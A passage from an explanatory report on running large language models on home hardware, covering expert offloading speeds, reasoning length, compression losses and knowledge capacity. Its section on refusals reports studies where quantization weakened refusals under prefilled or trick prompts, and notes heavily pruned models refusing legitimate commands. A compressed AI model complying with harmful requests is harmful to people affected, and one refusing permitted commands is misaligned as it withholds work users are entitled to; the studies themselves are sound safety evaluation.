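Reading 11 GB for each token at 3 GB a second takes 3.7 seconds, which would limit the model to 0.27 tokens a second if nothing were in memory already. Sleeping Robots, whose computer had 128 GB of memory, reached 0.42 tokens a second in a 24-token test, using a setting that skips the experts with the smallest shares and lowers quality somewhat. Waiting for the disk took 40% of the time and calculating with the experts took 47%, so even an infinitely fast drive would have raised the speed only to about 0.7 tokens a second.

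Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models, reduced the speed in this test from 0.42 to 0.29 tokens a second. A small module drafts several tokens, and the full model then checks them all in one pass. When the model fits in memory, this saves time because one reading of the weights serves several tokens. But each drafted token needs its own experts, and the number that Colibrì had to load rose from about 331 to 914 per token.

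The program's documentation, reproduced in CodeKK's *colibri*, gives a wide range of speeds for GLM-5.2. A laptop with 25 GB of memory generates 0.05 to 0.1 tokens a second when it starts with no experts in memory. A computer with the same processor and amount of memory as the Sleeping Robots one reached 1.83 tokens a second after warming up. A machine with six RTX 5090 cards, which can hold all the experts in memory, reached about 9. *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf* reports a similar result on modest hardware with another program, about 0.4 tokens a second with a 16 GB graphics card and 30 GB of ordinary memory.

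### Edge0: designing the model for the disk

Colibrì runs models as their developers released them, while the company Edge0 changes the model to suit the hardware. A drive can't start fetching the experts for layer 12 until layer 11 has finished, because the router needs layer 11's output to choose them. So the processor waits for the drive in layer after layer.

In Edge0's version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Lin and colleagues added a small network to most layers. It predicts which experts the next layer will need for the next token, so the drive can fetch them while the processor is still working on the current token. MiniCPM5-15B also predicts its experts, but Edge0 uses the predicted experts even when the original router would have chosen others. It also uses four experts per layer instead of eight. Additional training recovered most of the lost quality, but the average score on five tests still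 fell from 83.2 to 79.2, and the score on AIME 2026 fell from 92.7 to 86.6.

On a MacBook with 16 GB of memory, too little to hold the model, prediction raised the speed from 3.5 to 6.4 tokens a second. On a Mac mini with 24 GB, the model ran at 20.4 tokens a second and used 2.9 GiB of memory. An ordinary program that kept all the weights in memory ran at only 3.9 tokens a second, because the weights left too little room for everything else.

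The 2.9 GiB figure understates the memory used, because it leaves out the spare memory in which the operating system keeps copies of recently read files, including the experts. Turning off prediction on the Mac mini reduced the speed only to 19.9 tokens a second, probably because most of the experts were already in that spare memory. A computer with only 4 GB in total would have to read far more from disk and would run much more slowly.

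Edge0-145B, released on 12 November 2026, has 145 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active. Edge0 (2026) reports a peak memory use of 29 GB and more than 80 tokens a second on a laptop. The company trained this model for home computers from the start. The experts in each group of 64 share two large tables of weights, and each expert has only a small set of its own, so there is less data to store and move.

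The same announcement describes an expert library of about 40 GB in the computer's main memory, plus about 48 GB of vocabulary data on the drive. The library alone is larger than 29 GB, so that figure must leave something out, perhaps the same spare memory as before. KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026), a German news report, points out that Edge0 doesn't specify the laptop it tested, though the company gives one with 48 GB of memory as an example. That much memory is probably a more realistic requirement than 29 GB.

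A speed of 80 tokens a second is plausible on a fast laptop. At 4 bits, 10 billion active parameters take up 5 GB, so that speed would require reading 400 GB a second. The M5 Max can supply that (614 GB a second), but the M5 Pro can't unless speculative decoding produces several tokens for each reading of the weights, as Edge0 says it does. Most of the model's work happens in memory, though, so this speed doesn't show that a disk can deliver the same.

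### How long a task of 100,000 tokens takes

An agent that writes and tests software can easily produce 100,000 tokens of reasoning and code. The table shows how long this would take at the measured speeds. It also includes Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Colibrì ran at about 1.7 bits per weight, and GLM-5, an earlier model that takes up 392 GB. The speed for GLM-5 comes from oMLX, a program for Macs that collects its users' measurements.

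| Model | Machine | Tokens per second | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Laptop, 25 GB | 0.05–0.1 | 12–23 days |
| Kimi K3 | PC, 62 GB and a 24 GB graphics card | 0.35 | 3.3 days |
| GLM-5.2 | AMD desktop, 128 GB (Sleeping Robots) | 0.42 | 2.8 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Same processor and memory, warmed up | 1.83 | 15 hours |
| GLM-5.2 | Six RTX 5090 cards, all experts in memory | 9 | 3 hours |
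| GLM-5 | Mac with M3 Ultra, 512 GB, all in memory | 17 | 1.6 hours |
| Edge0's 35-billion-parameter model | MacBook M2, 16 GB | 6.4 | 4.3 hours |
| Edge0's 35-billion-parameter model | Mac mini, 24 GB | 20 | 1.4 hours |
| Edge0-145B | Laptop, company's own figure | 80 | 21 minutes |

Sleeping Robots suggests using such slow models for overnight jobs such as reviewing code or summarising documents. At 0.42 tokens a second, a model produces about 12,000 tokens in eight hours, enough for a short report but not for long reasoning.

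Most of these times are too optimistic because they rely on speeds measured with short texts, when the key-value cache is still small. In another oMLX measurement, GLM-4.6V slowed from 37.5 tokens a second at 1,000 tokens of text to 11.6 at 64,000. The time per token grew almost linearly with the length of the text. If that continued, generating a single text of 100,000 tokens would take about two hours, compared with 44 minutes at the starting speed. Splitting the work into several shorter texts would avoid part of the delay.

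### Can a smaller model reason for longer instead?

In 2024, Snell and colleagues published influential early evidence that a model could make up for its size by doing more work on each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the result as a rule of exchange: a small model that uses k times as much computation per answer can match one with k times as many parameters. It also gives a formula for how accuracy rises:

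accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

By this formula, each doubling of the reasoning length adds the same number of points, so going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens helps only as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Beyond a length that depends on the task, each doubling adds fewer points.

But counting computation ignores memory. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) studied how to get the highest accuracy from a fixed amount of memory. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and science questions (GPQA Diamond). Each model had to reason for a set number of tokens, from 2,000 to 30,000. If a model began to end its reasoning early, the program inserted the word "Wait" and let it continue. At the limit, the program prompted the model for its final answer.

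Small models can need more memory for long reasoning than for their weights. The 4-billion-parameter model needs 2.5 GB for its weights at 4 bits, but 4.4 GB for the cache of a 32,000-token answer. Kim and colleagues found that models with weights smaller than about 4.2 GB, the size of the 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, use memory poorly when they reason at length. On the mathematics test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 6,000 tokens beat the 0.6-billion-parameter model with 18,000, though each setup needs about 2.6 GB in total. At about 3.9 GB, the 4-billion-parameter model with 10,000 tokens beat the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 18,000. The larger model in each pair was also faster, because it wrote less.

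For models with more than 4.2 GB of weights, longer reasoning was the better use of memory until accuracy levelled off. With more than 10 GB in total, the best setups on the mathematics test all used over 20,000 tokens. Deleting less useful parts of the cache reduces the memory needed for long reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model kept nearly all its accuracy with a cache limited to 8,000 tokens, which takes about 1.1 GB, compared with 4.1 GB for the full cache of 30,000.

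These experiments cover one family of models, and Kim and colleagues expect the threshold to move as models improve. Still, the general pattern is that a computer with very little memory should run the largest model that fits, and that extra reasoning is worthwhile only once the model is reasonably capable.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open reasoning models and found that accuracy rose with computation and then levelled off, much later on hard tests such as AIME 2025 than on easier ones. More computation could not get a model to solve problems beyond its ability.

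Some models also stop before they reach the limit. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a version of Qwen3-4B finished within 16,000 tokens 99% of the time, so a larger allowance made no difference. According to the paper, the model's developers had probably trained it on answers up to that length.

Too much reasoning can lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that accuracy starts to fall at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 79% on basic arithmetic and similar questions, using 379 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning, the version trained to reason at length, scored 72% using 6,066. Limiting it to 1,024 tokens lowered its score further, to 53%.

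Results from late 2026 show the same dependence on model and task. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) limited models' reasoning to various lengths, then made them write their program. Qwen3-8B and two other models of similar size did better with a well-chosen limit than with no limit. On harder programming tasks, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B often kept improving as the limit rose, but so did two 7-billion-parameter models specialised in reasoning, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model benefits.

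Longer reasoning does little for tasks that depend on keeping track of a long text. In *LEAPS* (2026), raising the token limit from 8,000 to 32,000 brought no general improvement. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model ran out of tokens while following a series of cup swaps one by one. In another task, gpt-oss-120b assumed a pattern that wasn't there, a mistake that longer reasoning would not necessarily correct.

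Even when a small model can match a larger one by writing more tokens, it may not save any time. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at 8 bits reads about as many gigabytes of weights to write 30,000 tokens as the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits does to write 7,000. If the smaller model needs more than four times as many tokens for the same answer, the larger model is faster on any computer that can hold it.

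### One slow copy or many fast ones

A machine that can hold a model may not have enough memory to run several copies at once. The copies can share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache. Kim and colleagues calculate that the caches for 16 answers of 30,000 tokens each from Qwen3-32B take up 117 GB, over six times as much as the 4-bit weights. Writing the answers one after another requires memory for only one cache at a time, but takes much longer.

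Sharing also saves less reading in a mixture-of-experts model, because different texts use different experts. If each of eight texts picked 8 of 256 experts at random, a layer would need about 57 experts in total, seven times as many as for one text. The texts still share the rest of the model, so running them together raises total speed somewhat. On the Mac with 512 GB, GLM-5 wrote 17 tokens a second for one text and 44 in total for eight, or 5.5 for each. A smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, went from 81 tokens a second for one text to 175 in total for four on an M5 Max laptop, according to oMLX.

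Systems that run a model from disk can share much less work between requests. Edge0's system for the 35-billion-parameter model handles one request at a time. Colibrì can serve up to 16 conversations together and reads an expert only once when several of them need it, but conversations on different subjects would mostly need different experts.

At these short-text speeds, the 512 GB Mac could complete 38 tasks a day of 100,000 tokens each by running eight copies of GLM-5. The 25 GB laptop running the similar GLM-5.2 would need at least 12 days to complete one such task.

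## Which abilities suffer first when a model is compressed?

Compression tends to harm long, multi-step tasks before short answers. At 4 bits per weight, most scores stay about the same, but some models get worse at searching long documents and at languages other than English. At 3 bits, models often get worse at hard mathematics and long agent tasks. A mildly pruned model mainly loses facts, while heavy pruning ruins its reasoning. Distilled models can do poorly on tasks unlike their training examples. Much of this damage doesn't show up in average scores.

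### How an unchanged score can hide damage

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared the answers of Llama 2 and Yi chat models before and after compression, question by question. They call a change from right to wrong or wrong to right a flip. With six kinds of quantization, accuracy on seven tests changed by 2% or less, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

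Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 60 right. After compression, 15 of its answers change:

| Original answer | Questions | Unchanged | Now right | Now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 | – | 5 |
| Wrong | 40 | 30 | 4 | 6 (a different wrong answer) |

The new score is 55 + 4 = 59, a drop of one point. But 5 + 4 = 9 answers have flipped, and someone who relied on the five lost answers would notice. The example is realistic, since 4-bit quantization of the 6-billion-parameter Yi model changed 7 to 10% of its right answers on MMLU and 18 to 24% of its wrong ones.

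Wrong answers change more often because the model is less sure of them. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap in probability between the two most likely options averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small rounding error can reverse a close decision, and the runner-up is sometimes the right answer. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for this. If compression adds small random errors of typical size σ to the model's scores for each token, then

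share of choices that change ≈ ρ × σ ÷ √π

where ρ measures how common near-ties are. Halving the errors halves the number of changed choices.

Flips matter less to someone who cares only about the average score, but Dutta and colleagues found that models with many flips also did significantly worse in written conversations, where one changed word affects everything after it. Pruning causes flips too. As more weights or layers were removed from Llama 2 13B, flips rose steadily while its MMLU score barely changed.

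### Long documents and less common languages

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the main tests, a model had to find one or more facts hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of text. At 8 bits, scores fell by an average of less than one point across all tasks. At 4 bits, they fell by 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with the bitsandbytes format, which is the default in popular software.

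The losses grew with the length of the text. At 128,000 tokens, the average drop in the search tests reached 23 points with the worst 4-bit method. The losses depended just as much on the model. With the bitsandbytes format, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual search test, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6. Scores for writing factual biographies fell only 1 to 2 points at 4 bits, so quantization seems to harm the use of long texts more than the recall of facts.

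In the same search tests, 4-bit quantization lowered scores by 2 to 5 points in English and by up to 14 points in other widely used languages. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) found a smaller gap in a 103-billion-parameter model, which lost 0.7% in languages with the Latin alphabet and 1.9% in others. Human judges noticed considerably more damage than automatic scores showed. Mekala and colleagues found no consistent difference between alphabets, so the alphabet alone doesn't explain which languages lose the most.

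Small models are more vulnerable. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) quantized models with under 4 billion parameters to 3 bits and found that perplexity rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Adding a correction for each language, 0.12% of the model's size, reversed 70 to 83% of the perplexity increase in languages with other scripts, but recovered only 17 to 28% of the lost accuracy on exam questions. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) reports that English scores fell by at most 5.4%, while some small models scored worse than guessing in Hindi and Yoruba. Those models may already have been weak in these languages before quantization.

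### Long mathematical reasoning

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, quantized DeepSeek-R1's distilled students and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student with AWQ:

| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2025 (competition mathematics) | 45.0% | 43.3% | 30.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.5% | 35.8% | 25.4% |
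| MATH-500 (mixed mathematics) | 94.6% | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.4% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.5% |

At 3 bits, the model lost a third of its AIME score but almost none of its GSM8K score. Larger models lost much less. 3-bit AWQ lowered the average score on the five tests by 17 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 3 points at 32 billion. Training may matter as well, since QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME at 3 bits, while the distilled model of the same size lost 10. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) found that the full R1 at 2.51 bits had the best average of all R1's compressed versions, though it was also by far the largest.

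Severe quantization can also make a model write far more without making progress. *STEPQuant* (2026) examined models that keep a fixed-size memory of the text. With this memory uniformly rounded to 4 bits, a Kimi model wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved almost none of the problems. The paper's method, which rounds the memory more selectively, largely avoided this failure.

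### Agent tasks lasting many steps

Newer 3-bit methods preserve a model's performance on competition mathematics, but many still fail at agent work. In one example from *NariQ* (Kim, 2026), a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 96.9% on AIME, against 97.7% for the original. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks that take about 150 tool calls each, it solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. Versions at about 4 bits solved at least 90% as many.

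NariQ is Kim's own method. It measures quantization errors on text that the original model wrote during agent sessions, whereas many other methods use ordinary web text. It then gives more bits to the parts of the model where errors do the most harm.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | File size | DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 55.6 GB, including image input | 44 | 97.7% |
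| 3 bits | 10.1 GB | 47 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | 46 | 96.5% |
| 2 bits | 6.8 GB | 33 | 86.0% |

The 3-bit version also lost only 0.9 points on a multilingual mathematics test. If the method works as well on other models, the practical limit for quantizing a finished model would fall from about 4 bits to 2.5, cutting memory by another factor of 1.6. So far the evidence comes from one model, with one attempt per DeepSWE task, and a difference of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance.

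An agent can also make more mistakes at 4 bits with little change in its score. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested each version of a model as a customer-service agent in 456 conversations. In the telecom tasks, Gemma 4 31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these calls were for tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane mode switch.

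The score hardly changed because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation, which usually gave the model time to recover. With a limit of two failed calls, Jang and colleagues calculate that the gap would have been 16.7 points. An agent that can't undo its mistakes, for example when it makes payments, would face a similarly tight limit.

Only two of the ten combinations of model and task showed a significant increase in errors. Qwen3.6-27B called a missing tool in 0.4% of calls at 16 bits and 0.5% at 4 bits. Quantization mostly made existing mistakes more frequent, so a model's error rate before compression helps predict its errors afterward. Showing Gemma the list of its tools after each failed call cut its 4-bit error rate to 2.9%.

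Small tests of agents can mislead. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) tested how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recovered from temporary tool failures, using 20 tasks and five prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the result ranged from a 50-point advantage for the 4-bit version to a 35-point advantage for the 8-bit version, depending on the prompt.

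### Does pruning remove facts or reasoning first?

In 2023, facts seemed to be the weak point. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters, mainly with SparseGPT. They measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value:

| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
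| Answering trivia from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering with the facts in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Following a prompt that contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a simple rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |

Newer results only partly repeat this. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, narrowed the layers of two small Llama 3.2 models. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K fell, while instruction-following rose from 10% to 15% in the smaller model. Both were base models that already followed instructions poorly, so the increase is weak evidence about finished chat models.

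*UniComp* found the opposite order. After Wanda pruning, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. Different tests probably explain much of the disagreement. The prompt-based tasks from 2023 needed only short answers, while reasoning tests need a long chain of correct steps. The knowledge tests in *UniComp* were also multiple choice, which is easier than answering from memory.

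*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of compression depends on the question format. The team used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on questions that the original model answered correctly both with and without multiple-choice options. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original answered "Around 1427". The pruned model answered "the 15th century", but still picked the right date from a list. It failed without options but chose correctly with them on 12% of such questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

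The facts were mostly still there but had become harder to produce. Accuracy on a single answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions answered correctly at least once in ten attempts barely changed (57.0% to 56.3%). That is little help to a user who asks once and doesn't know which attempt is right. The drop in accuracy again varied widely by language, at 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

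Which abilities suffer first also depends on the degree of pruning. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reduced the number of experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses for each token, normally eight per layer. With six experts, the model kept 97.5% of its score on knowledge questions, a slightly smaller share than it kept on tasks that require longer answers. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge but only 13.5% on mathematics and programming. A model that makes occasional errors can still answer many short questions correctly, but one early error can spoil a whole proof or program.

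Removing layers especially harms mathematical ability. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers from the original models. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its score on multiple-choice tests, but 63% on tasks that required written solutions or summaries. Retraining it fully on GSM8K-style problems raised its GSM8K score from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original. Removing just one middle layer could make the model fail at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 but hardly affected its summaries.

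*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes some pruned models that reach the right answer but then repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) found that pruned Qwen models got the specifics of a command wrong before they lost its general purpose. For example, such a model might switch on a light as asked, but in the wrong room.

### Distillation and unfamiliar tasks

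A distilled student has its own weights, so researchers compare it with its teacher or with itself before distillation. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training a weaker model on ChatGPT's answers improved its style and instruction-following but did little for its factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. R1's students show that training on full reasoning works much better, though they too kept more of R1's ability on easier mathematics than on programming.

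How well a student model handles unfamiliar tasks depends heavily on its teacher. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a Qwen3-8B student learned from several versions of a science model. The most narrowly trained teacher produced the best results on the target tasks but severely damaged the student's other abilities. A teacher that had stayed closer to the original model during training produced a smaller gain but did much less damage.

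Skills can also carry over to new subjects. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a model only on mathematics, using a smaller specialist model as its teacher. Standard on-policy distillation raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond's science questions from 38.9% to 54.4%, but its instruction-following score fell from 26.3% to 25.9%. The paper's own version of the method improved both, to 56.5% and 27.0%. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), distillation during pre-training improved perplexity by up to 8.9% on text unlike the training data, compared with 4.3% on similar text. When a student model's skills are narrow, the cause is therefore more likely to be narrow training examples than distillation itself.

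### What happens to refusals?

Compression can weaken or strengthen a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, although the quality of ordinary text held steady or improved. Seven of those nine were 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ versions, out of eleven such versions tested. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ. With Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for home computers, the refusal rate, as judged by another AI model, changed by less than three percentage points.

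*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that harmful compliance rose in one and fell in another. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24% of cases, compared with 18% for the original. On 400 prompts designed to trick a model into complying, Llama 3.2 3B complied 35% of the time at 4 bits, down from 45%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at spotting harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

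Kadadekar had found the opposite for Llama 3.2 3B, whose refusals fell by more than 20 points with AWQ and GPTQ. The two studies used different prompts and different ways of rounding, and Kaya's experiments suggest that the rounding matters a lot. Random errors as large as the real rounding errors had almost no effect on average, but reversing the sign of every real error reversed the change in refusals. So the number of bits isn't enough to predict whether a particular compressed model will refuse more or less. Both studies found little change at 8 bits or with Q4_K_M.

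Compression can change which prompts a model refuses even when its overall refusal rate stays about the same. Kaya's 8-bit versions changed from refusing to complying, or the reverse, on 3 to 10% of the prompts with the prefilled start, but the two kinds of change roughly cancelled out. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence that compression has damaged safety training.

There is less evidence for the other methods. Heavy pruning made some of the smart-home models refuse legitimate commands. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models. The distilled models gave toxic answers to harmless prompts slightly more often (20.3% versus 17.7%) and stereotyped answers more than twice as often (10.5% versus 4.9%), but in one attack they leaked private information less often (49.7% versus 96.5%). These changes matter mostly to ordinary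 users, since anyone who has the weights and wants harmful answers can remove the safety training directly.

### Where the losses become clear

The table gives the approximate level of compression at which each ability clearly declines. An asterisk marks limited evidence, usually a single study or a few small models, and a dash means none of these studies tested the combination.

| Ability | Quantization | Pruning | Distillation |
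|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Small loss at 4 bits* | 30–40% of weights | Little gain from copying short answers* |
| Using facts or examples in a short prompt | – | 50–70% of weights* | – |
| Searching long documents | 4 bits, from about 64,000 tokens; varies by model | – | – |
| Languages other than English | 4 bits, mainly in small models | 50% of weights* | Half the layers removed, then distilled* |
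| Long mathematical reasoning | 3 bits with older methods; 2 bits with the newest* | 25% of layers, even after retraining; 50% of weights | About 7 billion parameters for R1's students* |
| Long agent tasks | 3 bits with most methods, 2 bits with the newest*; hidden errors at 4 bits in some models | Details of commands fail first* | – |
| Tasks unlike the training examples | – | – | When the teacher is very specialised* |
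| Refusing harmful requests | 4 bits, in either direction; little change at 8 bits | Heavy pruning can cause too many refusals* | Mixed changes in other safety behaviour* |

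## Is there a limit to how much knowledge fits in a small model?

Yes. In experiments, language models stored about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, and close to 2 for facts. Better training has made small models much stronger at mathematics and programming, but it hasn't measurably increased how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall. Looking facts up helps, as long as the model searches when it needs to and has some idea what to search for.

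### Why facts take up more room than skills

A model that can multiply can work out the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰ instead of storing them, but it has no way to calculate the year a particular university opened. If that year could be any of about 500, the model has to store log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits to get it right. Some facts do follow from others, so if everyone at a company works in the same city, a model can store that city once instead of once per employee.

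Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared the space needed to store a rule with the space needed to store a table of answers. They trained tiny models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 113 numbers there are 12,656 problems, and the models saw half of them in training. Storing the answers to that half as if they followed no pattern would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured for these models. The smallest models that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than that, and they solved nearly all the problems in the other half, which they could not have done from memory.

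### How many bits a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random, so the models could only memorise them. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the test, puts this information at about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and several designs levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact around 1,000 times in varied wording. After 100 times, they had stored about 1 bit per parameter.

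Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead of facts. Each token was one of 2,048, so it contained log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the model has memorised the other 10. Adding this up over all the strings gives

bits memorised = bits in the data − bits still needed when the model is available

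As the team added more strings, the total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This measure also counts partial memories too weak to produce a correct answer, which may be why the result is higher than the figure for facts.

A newer experiment supports the lower figure. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could recall every fact in a random set. Counting all parameters, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest sets. They also report that the model's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. That suggests a much higher capacity only because it leaves out the table that holds a list of numbers for every name, which contained 99% of the parameters in the model for 49,920 facts. Facts with a regular structure, such as sibling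 relations that hold in both directions, needed smaller models.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 35 billion parameters could hold 70 billion bits, or 8.75 GB. That would be enough for the invented biographies of about 1.5 billion people.

| Type of information | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random text (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 15.8 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 8.75 GB |
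| Facts seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 4.4 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, model then quantized to 4 bits (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | 3.1 GB |

Quantizing to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but quantizing to 4 bits with GPTQ reduced it by almost two thirds. The earlier tests on real models showed a much smaller loss at 4 bits, probably because those models held fewer facts than they had room for. At 8 bits, the 35-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB and holds at most 8.75 GB of facts. A file can't hold more information than its own size, so even perfect storage could shrink a model holding that many facts only fourfold without losing any.

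Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough to store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, based on their guess that these 20.5 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Real models also have to learn language and skills, and much of their training text is useless. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and the useful material was repeated 100 times, models stored only a twentieth as much of that material as they did without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, raised that to half.

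Mixture-of-experts models store facts in all their experts. In the same experiments, a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, yet an ordinary model of the same total size could store only 1.3 times as much knowledge. The mixture-of-experts model therefore needs somewhat more memory to store the same amount.

### Recall of obscure facts has not improved

These experiments used small models and artificial data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, published in April 2026 by Bojie Li of Pine AI and since revised, tests finished models on real facts. It uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question asks for the capital of Portugal, and a harder one asks for the year in which National Pingtung University of Education opened. The hardest tiers include questions about little-cited computer scientists. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing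 size. For example, a question is in the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The last tier contains questions that none of the six could answer correctly.

The revised version drops 89 ambiguous or faulty questions and scores 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. On the fitted trend, a 35-billion-parameter model answers about 49% of the questions and a 1.6-trillion-parameter model about 75%. Size helps most with moderately obscure facts in the fourth tier, where a tenfold increase adds 30 points, compared with 7 in the first tier. Reasoning before answering adds 2.3 points on average and nothing in the hardest tier, so running a model for longer can't replace the missing facts.

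To see whether newer models recall more, Li fitted the scores of 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

If the densing law applied to these facts, models of a given size would gain as much every 3.5 months as they would from doubling in size. With b at 14.9 points per tenfold increase in size, c would be 14.9 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The measured value was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no improvement. Even at the top of that interval, the size needed for a given score would fall only 1.8-fold a year, compared with 11-fold under the densing law.

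On other tests, too, models of a fixed size improved faster at skills than at recalling facts. Their scores rose by 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on MMLU, but by 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. However, Li had SimpleQA results for only ten models.

### How large are the closed models?

The first version of the paper attracted attention for its estimates of the sizes of closed models. Li ran the fit in reverse to infer size from score, and arrived at 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the analysis and found two serious problems.

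The first was the scoring. A wrong answer lost a point, but Li's program raised any negative score for a tier to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often. Without this floor, scores fell from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models with under a billion parameters, and from 0.57 to 0.51 for those with over 500 billion. The same range of sizes then covers a much wider range of scores, so GPT-5.5's lead over the largest open models implies a much smaller difference in size.

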